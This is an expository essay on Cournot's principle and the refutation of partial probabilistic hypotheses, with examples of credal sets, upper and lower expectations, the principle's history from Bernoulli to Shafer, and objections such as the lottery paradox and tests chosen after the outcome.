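# Cournot's principle and the refutation of partial probabilistic hypotheses

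## What a partial probabilistic hypothesis claims

A probabilistic hypothesis assigns probabilities to observations that nobody has made yet. The standard example is the claim that a coin is fair, meaning that each toss has an even chance of heads whatever the earlier tosses showed. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, so no finite record of tosses logically contradicts the claim. People still reject such claims, and they need a rule for when to do so. One candidate is Cournot's principle. In the strong form described in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, the principle is that an event of very small probability, singled out before the trial, will not happen.

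A hypothesis is partial if it fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, the hypothesis that the chance of a defect never exceeds one in a thousand sets an upper limit on a probability without giving its value. The rule needs more care here because a partial hypothesis does not assign a single probability to every event, so it is not obvious what "an event of very small probability" means.

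In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) held that observations must be able to contradict a scientific theory, which made the coin a problem for him. If the coin comes up "1" on every toss, the probability of the run under the equal-chance hypothesis shrinks with each toss but never reaches zero, so the run remains compatible with the hypothesis. Popper argued that the hypothesis does not rule out frequent freak runs either, because many long freak runs together form a single longer one, which also has a positive probability. Physicists nevertheless discard probability hypotheses as "practically falsified", and Popper thought they could do so only by a methodological decision to treat highly improbable events as prohibited. He then asked how improbable an event must be to count as prohibited, and what could justify any such threshold.

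Improbability alone cannot be the criterion for rejecting a hypothesis. Every record of 100 tosses has the same probability under the fair-coin hypothesis, 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, including the jumbled ones that nobody would find suspicious. An experimenter who rejected the hypothesis because the record was so improbable would reject it after every experiment. Measurements raise the same difficulty. *From Observations to Hypotheses* gives the example of a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve that physicists often use for instrument error. The curve allows every real number, so no reading contradicts it.

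### Complete and partial hypotheses

Suppose a process produces one outcome per round, and the history is the finite list of outcomes so far. A probability distribution over sequences gives every history a probability. The empty history has probability 1, and the probability of each history is the sum of the probabilities of the histories that extend it by one outcome.

The same information can also be given as a rule for the chances of the next outcome after each history. The probability of a whole record is the product of the chances along it. A fair coin gives the record 1, 0, 1 the probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. A "sticky" source that starts evenly and then repeats its last outcome with chance 0.9 gives the same record 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. In *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, De Cooman and De Bock (2021) call such a rule a forecasting system and treat the two forms as essentially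 equivalent, by Ionescu Tulcea's extension theorem.

A complete hypothesis is a single distribution over everything an observer will see. The fair coin and the sticky source are both complete, although neither settles what will happen. A partial hypothesis is a set of distributions, any of which may govern the observations. After each history, the forecasting system of a complete hypothesis gives one number for the chance that the next observation is a 1, whereas de Cooman and De Bock also allow forecasting systems that give an interval.

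A partial hypothesis can be useful even to someone who can state complete ones, because the true complete hypothesis may be too complicated for them to state. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, observes that learning theory often assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right, which requires the environment to be simpler than the learner. But a very complicated environment can still have some simple features that a forecaster can hope to learn. Kosoy calls a partial hypothesis an "incomplete model", and the idea became central to infra-Bayesian learning theory, a programme in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how its arm moves and how objects respond, but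 only a set of distributions can describe the behaviour of the people in the house, which may depend on what the robot did to them earlier.

A set of distributions is also different from ignorance about a fixed number. Suppose the chance of a 1 is somewhere between 0 and 0.4, and someone puts a uniform prior on that range and averages. The result is a single distribution, and so a complete hypothesis. Unlike the range alone, it implies that the chance of a 1 in the first round is exactly 0.2 and that the share of 1s will converge to some limit with probability one. If the hypothesis is only that the chance stays between 0 and 0.4, the chance could alternate between 0 and 0.4 in blocks of rounds, each a hundred times longer than the one before, and the share of 1s would never settle.

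### Three examples

Three partial hypotheses will serve throughout.

- Hypothesis A: on every round the chance of a 1 is at most 0.4, whatever came before. The outcomes are 0 and 1.
- Hypothesis B: the outcomes are again bits, and each second bit repeats the bit before it. The first bit of each pair is unrestricted.
- Hypothesis C: there are three possible outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, and each has probability at least 0.1 on every round, whatever came before.

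B and C come from Kosoy, who also gives a physical reading of C. In this reading, a sensor outputs one of the three values uniformly at random with probability 0.3 and otherwise reports the real state of the process. Each value then has probability at least 0.3/3 = 0.1, however the process behaves. Conversely, if the three probabilities are all at least 0.1, subtracting 0.1 from each leaves a total of 0.7, and dividing the remainders by 0.7 gives a valid distribution for the hidden state. So C amounts to the claim that the observations could have come through such a sensor, with no claim about the underlying process.

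A finite record contradicts a partial hypothesis when every distribution in the set gives that record probability zero. A single pair of bits contradicts B if the first bit is 0 and the second is 1, and bad luck cannot explain the contradiction. The first bits alone cannot contradict B, because B is equally compatible with first bits that come from a fair coin, the text of a novel or an opponent who has read the forecasts.

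No finite record contradicts A. One member of the set makes the rounds independent, each with a 0.4 chance of a 1, so it gives a record with *k* ones in *n* rounds the probability 0.4ᵏ × 0.6ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is always positive. A single 1 eliminates another member, the distribution on which every outcome is certainly 0, but a record contradicts A only if it eliminates every member. No finite record eliminates even one member of C, because each gives every record of *n* rounds a probability of at least 0.1ⁿ.

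But twenty 1s in a row would surely make anyone drop A. The chance of each 1 is at most 0.4 given the bits before it, so the run has probability at most 0.4²⁰, about one in 91 million, under every distribution in the set. This is the same problem as with the fair coin, except that A sets an upper bound on the probability instead of an exact value. B avoids the problem only because it gives some events a probability of exactly zero. If B said only that each second bit repeats the bit before it with probability at least 0.99, a single mismatch would no longer contradict it.

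Partial hypotheses can also be true together, as Kosoy points out, whereas two different complete hypotheses about the same observations cannot. A source of independent bits with a 0.3 chance of 1 satisfies both A and the looser hypothesis with a ceiling of 0.5. Asserting two partial hypotheses together leaves only the distributions that belong to both sets, sometimes very few. A and B share only the distribution that always produces zeros. If the first bit of a pair had any chance of being 1, then after a 1, B would require the second bit to be 1 with certainty, while A would cap that chance at 0.4. So the first bit must always be 0, and the second repeats it.

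### Credal sets and convexity

The mathematics works best for sets of distributions that are convex and closed. A set is convex if, whenever it contains *P* and *Q*, it also contains every mixture *wP* + (1 − *w*)*Q* with a weight *w* between 0 and 1. One can picture the mixture as a hidden lottery, held once at the start, that decides whether *P* or *Q* will generate the whole sequence. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The set defined by "the chance is strictly below 0.4" is not closed, because it contains 0.39, 0.399, 0.3999 and so on but excludes their limit, 0.4. A credal set is a non-empty, closed, convex set of distributions.

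All three examples qualify. A's condition can be written as an inequality: the probability of a history followed by a 1 is at most 0.4 times the probability of the history. Any weighted average or limit of distributions that satisfy this inequality also satisfies it. The same reasoning applies to B, which consists of equations that set the probabilities of certain histories to zero, and to C, which consists of inequalities like A's but with "at least 0.1" in place of "at most 0.4".

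Some natural hypotheses are not convex. One example is the hypothesis that the rounds are independent and the chance of a 1 is some constant no greater than 0.4. In an equal mixture of the distributions with constants 0 and 0.4, the chance of a 1 in the first round is 0.2. Once a 1 has appeared, the constant 0 is ruled out and the chance rises to 0.4. Because the chance depends on earlier rounds, the mixture does not satisfy the hypothesis, though it does belong to A, which doesn't require a constant chance.

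*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) credits the name "credal set" to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the general theory of such sets to Peter Walley. In that tradition the set usually represents a person's state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates it with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of red is 1/3, while the chance of blue may lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution makes both preferences maximise expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires blue to be more likely than red.

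A partial hypothesis uses the same kind of set, but to make a claim about what governs the observations. This matters for refutation because a claim about the urn can be false, while a person's uncertainty about the urn may be reasonable whatever is drawn from it.

### Upper and lower expectations

Under a single distribution, the expected value of a payoff is the average of its possible amounts, each weighted by its probability. A credal set gives a range of expected values, one for each distribution in the set. The payoff's upper expectation is the largest of these values, and its lower expectation is the smallest.

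Suppose a ticket pays 1 unit if the next outcome is 1 and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance of a 1, the ticket's expected value is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. Under A, *p* can be anything from 0 to 0.4, so the upper expectation is 0.4 and the lower expectation is 0. De Cooman and De Bock show that, for a single binary outcome, the upper and lower expectations always occur at the ends of the interval. The upper expectation uses the highest permitted *p* when the payoff is larger on a 1, and the lowest when it is larger on a 0. A ticket that pays 1 unit on a 0 therefore has an upper expectation of 1 under A, from *p* = 0, and a lower expectation of 0.6, from *p* = 0.4.

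| Hypothesis | The ticket pays 1 unit if | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the next outcome is 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A | the next outcome is 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| A | the next two outcomes are both 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | the first bit of the next pair is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | the two bits of the next pair agree | 1 | 1 |
| C | the next outcome is 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The width of the range shows how much the hypothesis leaves open. B fixes the value of one ticket but puts no useful bound on the value of the other. Under C, the maximum is 0.8 because each of the other two outcomes must have a probability of at least 0.1.

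The upper expectation of a sum is at most the sum of the upper expectations, whereas ordinary expectations add exactly. Under A, the tickets on 1 and on 0 have upper expectations of 0.4 and 1, which sum to 1.4, but the two together always pay exactly 1. The totals differ because no single distribution maximizes the expected value of both tickets. The lower expectation of a payoff is minus the upper expectation of its negative, so either determines the other. Adding the missing mixtures to a non-convex set of distributions changes neither upper nor lower expectations, because the expected value under a mixture lies between the expected values under the distributions being mixed.

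De Cooman and De Bock read these numbers as prices. A forecaster who announces the interval from 0 to 0.4 commits to selling the ticket on 1 at any price of 0.4 or more, and to buying it only at 0 or less. If A is true, the forecaster has no expected loss from selling at 0.4, whichever member of the set is correct. Betting can therefore test A, because a customer who grows rich by buying at that price has some initial evidence against it.

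### Hypotheses for an agent that acts

In A, B and C the observer only watches, but infra-Bayesian theory mostly concerns agents whose actions affect what they see next. For such agents, an environment is a rule that gives the distribution of the next observation for each history and action, where the history now includes past actions. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for each history, possibly at random. An environment and a policy together determine an ordinary distribution over histories.

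For Appel and Kosoy, a partial hypothesis about an environment assigns each action a credal set over the next observation. They describe an adversarial environment that may choose any distribution in the set, and its choice can change from round to round and depend on the full history. They work with the lower expectation because their agent's goal is reward it can count on, whereas a test of the hypothesis uses the upper expectation. They call such a hypothesis a true model if its credal sets contain the real environment's distribution for every history and action.

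Whether a record of observations refutes a partial hypothesis is a separate question from whether the hypothesis is true, and the two answers can differ in a particular case. For example, A can be true of a source that happens to produce twenty 1s in a row. It can also be false of a source whose chance of a 1 is always 0.41, even though that source may run for a long time without producing anything that looks out of place.

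## Cournot's principle and its history

The axioms of probability only relate probabilities to one another. If a coin is fair and its tosses are independent, the axioms imply that ten heads in a row has probability 1/1024, but they imply nothing about what a real coin will do. Cournot's principle links probabilities to real outcomes. Under this principle, an event of very small probability, named before the trial, will not happen on that trial. If it does happen, anyone who accepts the principle has to give up the hypothesis that made it so improbable, so the event can serve as a test event.

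The statistician Glenn Shafer, writing in *ERCIM News* in 2026, lists "the principle of improbability" and "the principle of practical certainty" as other names for the rule. The second name fits the rule's other form, that an event with a probability close to one will happen.

### Strong and weak forms

The rule as just stated is the strong form, which concerns a single trial. The weak form is that events of very small probability happen very rarely when the trial is repeated many times. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace the distinction to the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The two forms have different consequences for a single series of coin tosses.

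Both arguments begin with Jacob Bernoulli's theorem, published in 1713. Take *n* independent trials of an event with probability *p*, and let *m* be the number of trials on which it happens. For any margin ε > 0, the probability that *m/n* differs from *p* by more than ε shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. A standard modern bound on that probability is 2e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and a margin of 0.03, the bound is 2e⁻¹⁸, or about 3 in 100 million.

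The strong form turns this into a prediction as follows.

1. Treat the whole series of 10,000 tosses as one trial.
2. Before the first toss, name the event *D*: the share of heads will fall outside the range from 0.47 to 0.53.
3. By Bernoulli's theorem, the hypothesis of a fair coin with independent tosses gives *D* a probability of at most 3 in 100 million.
4. By the strong form, *D* will not happen, so the share of heads in this series will lie between 0.47 and 0.53.

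If 5,400 heads turn up, the hypothesis is refuted. Shafer and Vovk point out that this requires no separate theory of statistical testing, because the strong form of Cournot's principle already justifies rejecting a hypothesis when its test event occurs.

Under the weak form, only the fourth step changes. If many people each toss a coin 10,000 times, *D* will happen in very few of their series. The share of heads is therefore usually close to one half, but any particular series could be an exception. Treating the batch of series as a single trial and applying Bernoulli's theorem again doesn't rule out exceptions, because the weak form then implies only that *D* happens in few series in most batches, and the same qualification is needed at every further level.

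The Italian mathematician Guido Castelnuovo based his 1919 textbook on a general statement of this kind, which he called the empirical law of chance: in a long run of identical trials, each event's frequency approaches its probability, and the approximation usually improves with more trials. The weak form is the special case in which the probability is close to zero, and together with Bernoulli's theorem it implies the general law. But anyone who estimates a probability from one observed frequency assumes that what usually happens has happened this time, and Shafer and Vovk identify that assumption with the strong form. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov wrote in 1956 that the assumption is reasonable only if there is some reason to think that the case at hand has no special features.

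### From moral certainty to physical impossibility

In *Ars Conjectandi*, Bernoulli described probability as a part of certainty. Anything with even a very small part of certainty is possible, and anything whose probability is close enough to full certainty is "morally certain". He suggested 999/1000 as sufficient. This idea gave his theorem a practical use. The theorem shows that a long-run frequency very probably lies near the true probability, so if very probable things count as morally certain, an observer can use the frequency as an estimate.

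In the 1760s Jean d'Alembert asked whether a very long run of heads is possible. He thought that a run of a hundred was metaphysically possible but physically impossible, and that it had never happened and never would. In 1777 Buffon replied, in effect, that moral and physical certainty differ only in degree. He considered an event with probability 9999/10000 morally certain, and one with a much higher probability, such as tomorrow's sunrise, physically certain.

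Antoine Augustin Cournot (1801–1877), known to economists for his work on duopoly, moved the discussion towards physics in a treatise of 1843. Its fourth chapter is titled "Randomness. Physical possibility and impossibility" in Oscar Sheynin's 2013 translation, *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*. Cournot could use geometric probability, which compares lengths, areas or volumes instead of counting equally likely cases. With a million equally likely cases, no possible event has a probability below one in a million, but an area, and with it a probability, can be as small as we like. His example was a heavy cone balanced on its tip. This is mathematically possible, but the cone balances in a vanishing share of the positions it could take, so Cournot called the event physically impossible. He said the same of a long series of trials in which the frequency of an event differs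 substantially from its probability.

*Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (Shafer, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Cournot explains that an "infinitely small" probability can only be exceedingly small, not exactly zero, because the tip of a real needle is not a mathematical point. Later in the century, Ludwig Boltzmann used this kind of impossibility in physics. He argued that heat does not flow back from a cold body to a hot one because the states in which it would do so have a vanishingly small probability.

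### The only link to the world

Cournot seems to have been the first to claim that probabilities have meaning only through the principle that very improbable events do not happen. This claim is stronger than the principle itself, which a person can accept while thinking that probabilities also have some other meaning. Cournot wrote that only the remark about physically impossible events gives the mathematical theory any "objective and phenomenal value", by which he meant a bearing on things that people can observe. On this view, a probability of 0.3 has observable meaning only through the events of probability near zero or one that can be built out of it, such as a frequency far from 0.3 in a long series.

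French mathematicians took up the thesis in the 1920s. Jacques Hadamard based probability on two notions, equally likely events and very unlikely events, and observed that the first is an idealization that nobody can verify. If someone throws a cup of sand, the chance that any particular grain hits the ground first is negligible, even if some grains are more likely than others to do so. This example is close to a test of a partial hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is only that no grain in a cup of ten million is more than ten times as likely as the average grain to land first. Then a grain named beforehand has at most one chance in a million of landing first under every distribution that the hypothesis allows.

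Hadamard's pupil Paul Lévy stated the thesis most clearly, in his *Calcul des probabilités* of 1925. He argued that equally likely cases are enough for the mathematics but leave the probabilities subjective, and that only the notion of a very unlikely event gives the results practical significance. In his account, this notion and Bernoulli's theorem together make an objective probability a physical constant like length or weight, which can be measured approximately by counting how often an event occurs.

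Émile Borel had written about practical certainty since 1906, though Shafer and Vovk find it hard to see the "only link" thesis in his early work. In 1939 he proposed treating probabilities as negligible at 10⁻⁶ on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. He called the principle "the fundamental law of chance" in 1941 and "the only law of chance" in 1943, the name he kept.

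We can compare these levels by counting how many heads in a row a fair coin must produce before the probability of the run drops below each level.

| Author | Negligible probability | Heads in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli (moral certainty) | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Buffon (moral certainty) | 1 in 10,000 | 14 |
| Borel (human scale) | 10⁻⁶ | 20 |
| Borel (terrestrial scale) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 50 |
| Borel (cosmic scale) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 167 |

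D'Alembert's run of a hundred heads is negligible on Borel's terrestrial scale but not on his cosmic one. The choice of level matters a great deal for a short record but less for predictions about frequency, because the bound in Bernoulli's theorem falls exponentially with the number of tosses. By the bound given earlier, predicting the share of heads to within 0.01 takes about 73,000 tosses at the human level and 579,000 at the cosmic level, which is only eight times as many for a threshold 10⁴⁴ times stricter.

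According to Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, Borel, Lévy and Kolmogorov held the strong form of the principle, while Fréchet and Aleksandr Chuprov, the statistician who championed Cournot in Russia, preferred the weak form. Fréchet had adopted Castelnuovo's approach in a 1924 textbook written with Maurice Halbwachs. That approach led him to the same view as Lévy, that objective probability is a physical constant measured by frequency, though his argument for it had the gap described above.

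The name also comes from Fréchet. Chuprov had spoken of "Cournot's lemma", and his student Oskar Anderson of "Cournot's bridge". Fréchet thought that "lemma" should be kept for purely mathematical results and suggested "Cournot's principle" at a Paris congress in 1949. By 1955 he had come to doubt that Cournot should get so much of the credit and changed the name to "the principle of Buffon-Cournot", but nobody seems to have followed him.

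### Kolmogorov's Principles A and B

Kolmogorov's *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1933) gave probability the axioms that mathematicians still use. Two of its pages explain how the axioms apply to the world. They begin with a set of conditions that can be repeated indefinitely, such as those for flipping a coin twice. Under further requirements, which Kolmogorov did not spell out, an event *E* has a number P(*E*) with two properties:

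- Principle A: if the conditions are repeated a large number of times, *n*, and *E* occurs *m* times, one can be practically certain that *m/n* will differ only slightly from P(*E*).
- Principle B: if P(*E*) is very small, one can be practically certain that *E* will not occur when the conditions are realized just once.

Principle B is the strong form of Cournot's principle. Principle A looks redundant because it follows from B by the four-step argument above. Shafer and Vovk give two reasons why Kolmogorov may have wanted both.

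One reason is the order of his exposition. Kolmogorov used frequencies to motivate the axioms. For example, if two events cannot occur together, the frequency with which one or the other occurs is the sum of their separate frequencies, so it is natural to require that their probabilities add too. Bernoulli's theorem follows from the axioms, so he could not appeal to it at that stage.

The other reason is that the derivation of A applies Principle B to a whole series of repetitions, so it needs a hypothesis about the series that includes independence, which may fail. Even if the repetitions are independent, a model that is accurate enough for one trial may not be accurate enough for a million. Suppose a coin's real chance of heads is 0.505 and someone models it as 0.5. The error hardly matters for one toss. But in a million tosses, the model gives a probability below 10⁻¹³ to a share of heads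 above 0.504, which the real coin produces about 98% of the time. The strong form rightly counts such a result against the claim that the chance is exactly 0.5. Anyone who meant only that the chance is about 0.5 should have stated a partial hypothesis.

Kolmogorov cautioned that when a great many assertions are each practically certain, we cannot infer whether all of them are true. For instance, if one series of tosses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large deviation, it is practically certain that at least one of 10,000 independent series will have such a deviation. He also denied that an event of probability zero is impossible. By Principle B, it is practically impossible on a single occasion, but it may still occur in a long series, as long as its frequency stays very small.

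Kolmogorov did not think that every uncertain event has a probability. In a 1951 encyclopedia article, he called the existence of a definite probability under given conditions a hypothesis that needs verification or justification in each case. That leaves room for claims that assign probabilities to some events but not others, although he gave no rule for testing such claims.

The Swedish statistician Harald Cramér repeated the two principles in his influential 1946 textbook, but he described B as a particular case of A. Only the weak form of Cournot's principle is a particular case of A. Principle B concerns a single realization of the conditions, and no statement about long-run frequency implies it.

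### How the principle differs from frequentism and from degrees of belief

In philosophy, frequentism is the view that a probability is a relative frequency. Shafer (2016), in *What does "frequentist" mean?*, credits the word to the philosopher Ernest Nagel in 1936 and notes that statisticians use it more loosely. Many of them hold only that some probabilities are frequencies and that a probability model must be testable against observations, and they use Cournot's principle to test it.

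The two positions interpret Bernoulli's theorem differently. The theorem gives a high probability to the statement that the frequency will be close to *p*. If every probability is a frequency, this must mean that most long series have a frequency close to *p*, which is again the "usually" of the weak form. Under the strong form, it means that the frequency in this particular series will be close to *p*, so the frequency is a prediction from the hypothesis rather than the definition of probability.

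Cournot's principle also applies where nothing can be repeated. Shafer's example is the Dow Jones average from 1896 to the present. A model may treat the whole history of the index as a single random outcome. There will never be a second such history, so no one can count how often its features occur. But the model gives some features very small probabilities, and an observer who names one of them in advance can check whether it occurs. Kolmogorov, whose philosophy Shafer and Vovk describe as frequentist, required repeatable conditions, but Shafer argues that he could have done without Principle A and relied on Principle B alone, as Lévy and Borel did.

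Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti, the best-known of them, agreed that one should act as if an event of very small probability will not happen. He thought this was a tautology, because giving an event a tiny probability just means being nearly sure that it will not happen. On his view the principle connects a person's beliefs with their conduct, and if the event does happen, this does not show that the earlier belief was mistaken, whereas on Cournot's view it refutes a claim about the world.

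Still, the older authors did not divide objective from subjective as sharply as later philosophers did. For Borel and Lévy, a probability starts out subjective and becomes objective when it comes close enough to zero or one. Jean Ville, who recast the principle in terms of gambling in 1939, wrote that such extreme probabilities have a "subjective meaning", as near-certainty or near-impossibility. Shafer sees no real conflict between these views, because certainty involves both a subject who is certain and an object the subject is certain about.

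### Why the principle faded

The principle still had defenders in the early 1950s. Anderson and the Dutch statistician David van Dantzig wanted to base statistical testing on it, and Hans Richter's German probability textbook of 1956 made it the basis for applications. But Boris Gnedenko's textbook of 1950 and Michel Loève's of 1955 did not mention it, and by 2006 Shafer had not seen it in any textbook of mathematical probability later than Richter's.

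A change in the mathematics is part of the explanation. The American Joseph Doob extended Kolmogorov's framework to continuous-time processes, where a single outcome is an entire history. Such a history often cannot be repeated, so Principle A no longer gives its probabilities a meaning. This explains only the loss of Principle A, because Principle B works for a single trial and, as Shafer notes, would have served Doob well. Doob didn't look for a replacement because he didn't think mathematicians had to provide an interpretation. In a 1940 debate with the frequentist Richard von Mises, he said that practitioners should rely on a judicious mixture of theory and experience.

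Shafer and Vovk put more weight on politics and on the division of academic labour. War and persecution broke up the circles in which mathematicians discussed the meaning of probability. Mathematical leadership passed from Paris to the United States and to Moscow. Philosophical debate could be dangerous in Moscow, and Kolmogorov wrote very little about interpretation after 1933. Meanwhile, the philosophy of probability became the work of professional philosophers. The leading ones in post-war America, Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach, had come from Germany and Austria, and they did not mention the principle in their treatises. Karl Popper was sympathetic to it but never made it central to his own account.

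These circumstances partly explain why few people argued for the principle after the war, but the tradition that Carnap and Reichenbach brought with them had also rejected it long before. In 1886 the German philosopher Johannes von Kries argued that Bernoulli's theorem shows only that a large deviation is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes, and not what will actually happen. Emanuel Czuber's textbook of 1903 raised the related objection that an event can happen however small its probability. British writers such as John Venn agreed that rare events are not impossible. Shafer and Vovk suggest that the dispute between Cournot and von Kries can be seen as a quibble about words, since both would act as if the improbable event will not happen. They seem right about how both would act, but without some commitment like Cournot's, the event's occurrence gives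 no reason to reject the hypothesis that made it improbable.

Shafer and Vovk defend the principle themselves, and they acknowledge that a reader who finds it incoherent may not need a sociological explanation. Other experts reject the principle. Shafer's 2024 lecture quotes Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, who call it "a remarkably persistent fallacy".

In the same lecture he asks why hardly anyone before about 1960 worried that lotteries refute the principle. Many mathematicians and philosophers now think they do, since some ticket wins although each had a tiny chance. Lotteries were already familiar by then. In an old French state lottery, officials drew five numbers from 90, which can be done in 43,949,268 ways if the order is ignored. The government disregarded the possibility that anyone would guess all five, although some set of five was bound to come up.

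Shafer offers two possible answers. The first is that earlier authors understood certainty differently. For the theologian Jean Gerson, who died in 1429, moral certainty came from probable conjectures that favour one side, not from demonstration. Someone who is certain in this sense of each of many separate claims is not obviously committed to their all being true together.

The second answer is that earlier authors did not begin with a probability measure, the function that gives every event in a large collection its probability. They built up probabilities for particular events as they needed them, and Shafer cites Georg Bohlmann's axioms of 1901 as an example. A modern hypothesis assigns probabilities to all these events from the start, including the improbable ones. If the principle applied to every improbable event, it could rule out every possible outcome.

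Kolmogorov's axioms begin with a probability measure, and his first caution shows he knew that many events can each be practically certain without being practically certain together. He took this as a limit on how to use the principle, not as a reason to abandon it. That counts in favour of the first answer, because starting from a measure evidently did not make him think the problem was fatal. Neither answer directly explains why the principle fell out of favour, though. Gnedenko and Loève had left it out several years before the lottery objection became prominent, so the objection probably did more to keep the principle out of favour than to cause its initial decline.

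## Objections to Cournot's principle

### The lottery paradox

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg used a large lottery to show that a rule for accepting probable statements can lead to a contradiction. His argument can be applied to Cournot's principle using a fair lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner.

1. Each ticket has one chance in a million of winning.
2. If the threshold for "very small" is one in 100,000, the principle implies that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket.
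3. Anyone who accepts each of these statements must also accept that they are all true together.
4. So no ticket will win, which contradicts the rules of the lottery.

The contradiction depends on inferring that all the tickets will lose from the claim that each one will, and Kyburg himself gave up that inference. One reason to reject it is that the small chances of each ticket winning add up. A given ticket loses with probability 0.999999, and ten given tickets all lose with probability 0.99999. For half a million tickets the probability is one half, and for the whole million it is zero. Bruno Galvan, who works on the foundations of quantum mechanics, makes the same point in *Generalization of the Born rule* (2018). He observes that events that each have a probability close to one may have no outcome in common, so he claims only "empirical certainty" for each of them.

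If a million statements of the form "this ticket will lose" are each true, they are all true together. Someone who declines to combine them must therefore treat each one as less than an established truth, perhaps as a working assumption for decisions about that ticket alone. If we read Cournot's principle as a universal law, under which no event with probability below the threshold ever happens, any large lottery shows that the law is false, since one ticket wins. The principle is tenable only if it is restricted to an event that someone singles out in advance. A person who names one ticket before the draw can then predict without contradiction that it will lose.

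In his 2024 lecture, Shafer proposes to replace certainty with prediction. He treats all the probabilities that a hypothesis supplies as forecasts, from which people single out a few of the high ones as predictions. People must make predictions in advance and have time only for simple ones. The old French lottery had more than five billion possible ordered draws of five numbers, and Shafer writes, "We cannot make 5 billion predictions." De Finetti had wanted to keep forecasts and do without predictions. He thought that a prediction places a guess among the established facts, and that adding "I believe" or "perhaps" does not help.

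"Prediction" seems a better word than "certainty", since nobody has to predict everything that is probable. But lack of time cannot be the whole answer. A short computer program could print "this ticket will lose" for all million tickets, and each prediction would be as simple as the next. The chances of error, however, would add up to a million times one millionth, which is 1. Shafer allows for this by advising people who make multiple predictions to consider the total capital behind them as well as their simplicity. In *ERCIM News* in 2026, he added the restriction that we may predict that a forecaster will withstand a test only if the forecaster has withstood similar tests before. This makes prediction a form of induction from past experience. It does not protect a new hypothesis from refutation, for which Shafer has a separate rule.

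### Tests chosen after the outcome

In a fair lottery with a million tickets, whichever ticket wins had a one-in-a-million chance. A critic who may choose the test event after the draw can therefore always refute the claim that the lottery was fair. The same problem arises with coin tosses, because any particular long sequence is improbable. Naming the event in advance solves the problem, but *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (Gurevich and Passmore, 2011) argues that this requirement is too strict.

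One of their examples is the real case of Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and the clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, who drew lots to decide which party would get the top line of the ballot. The Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure, but nobody punished Caputo. If each party had an even chance in every drawing, the probability that the Democrats would lose at most once was 42/2⁴¹, about one in 52 billion. Presumably nobody had named this event before the drawings began, yet it would be strange to dismiss the result as another improbable record.

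Gurevich and Passmore therefore require only that someone specify the test event independently of the outcome. Suppose Grant draws a card, and Yuri, who has not seen it or spoken to Grant, then names it. This is as surprising as a correct guess made before the draw, because Yuri had no information about the outcome. But the judges in the Caputo case knew the results, so they could not have met a strict requirement of ignorance.

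Gurevich and Passmore rely on simplicity when an event is described after its outcome is known. If 41 tosses of a coin produce a jumbled record, nobody is surprised. If every toss except the last comes up heads, people suspect cheating, although both records have probability 2⁻⁴¹. Gurevich and Passmore argue that "all heads except the last" is so simple that someone could naturally have written it down beforehand. A simple description can therefore count as independent even when the person giving it knows the outcome.

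This requires a measure of simplicity. One candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. No algorithm can compute it for every string, and it doesn't depend on the circumstances of a case. Gurevich and Passmore illustrate the second drawback with an invented lottery in the state of Georgia. The organiser, John, sells over 10 million tickets, and his wife Donna wins with one of her three. Her win is suspicious, but its shortest description on a general-purpose computer need not be shorter than that of a stranger's win.

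They instead write a small logical language for each case and count the symbols in the shortest formula that defines an event. The language for the lottery has terms for John, his close relatives and his close friends, so a short formula can express "the winner is a close relative or close friend of John". No formula can pick out a particular stranger, because the language does not distinguish between people outside John's circle.

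Suppose a language contains 1,000 short descriptions, each of an event with a probability of at most one in a billion. The chance that any of these events happens is at most one in a million. A critic who picks one of them after seeing the outcome has in effect named all 1,000 in advance, and the threshold can be set low enough to allow for that. Shafer (2018) likewise argues in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* that a low enough threshold can cover many notable events at once. The theory of algorithmic randomness goes further, using a single universal test to cover all simple events.

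The count assumes that the language was fixed before the draw. A critic who builds the language after learning who won can include a term for the winner. Gurevich and Passmore advise the builder to know as little as possible about the outcome and to keep the language small. They also admit that the language may leave out something relevant, such as a stranger who is secretly the organiser's lover. Simplicity is a weaker safeguard than naming the event in advance, and it still requires committing to the language in advance.

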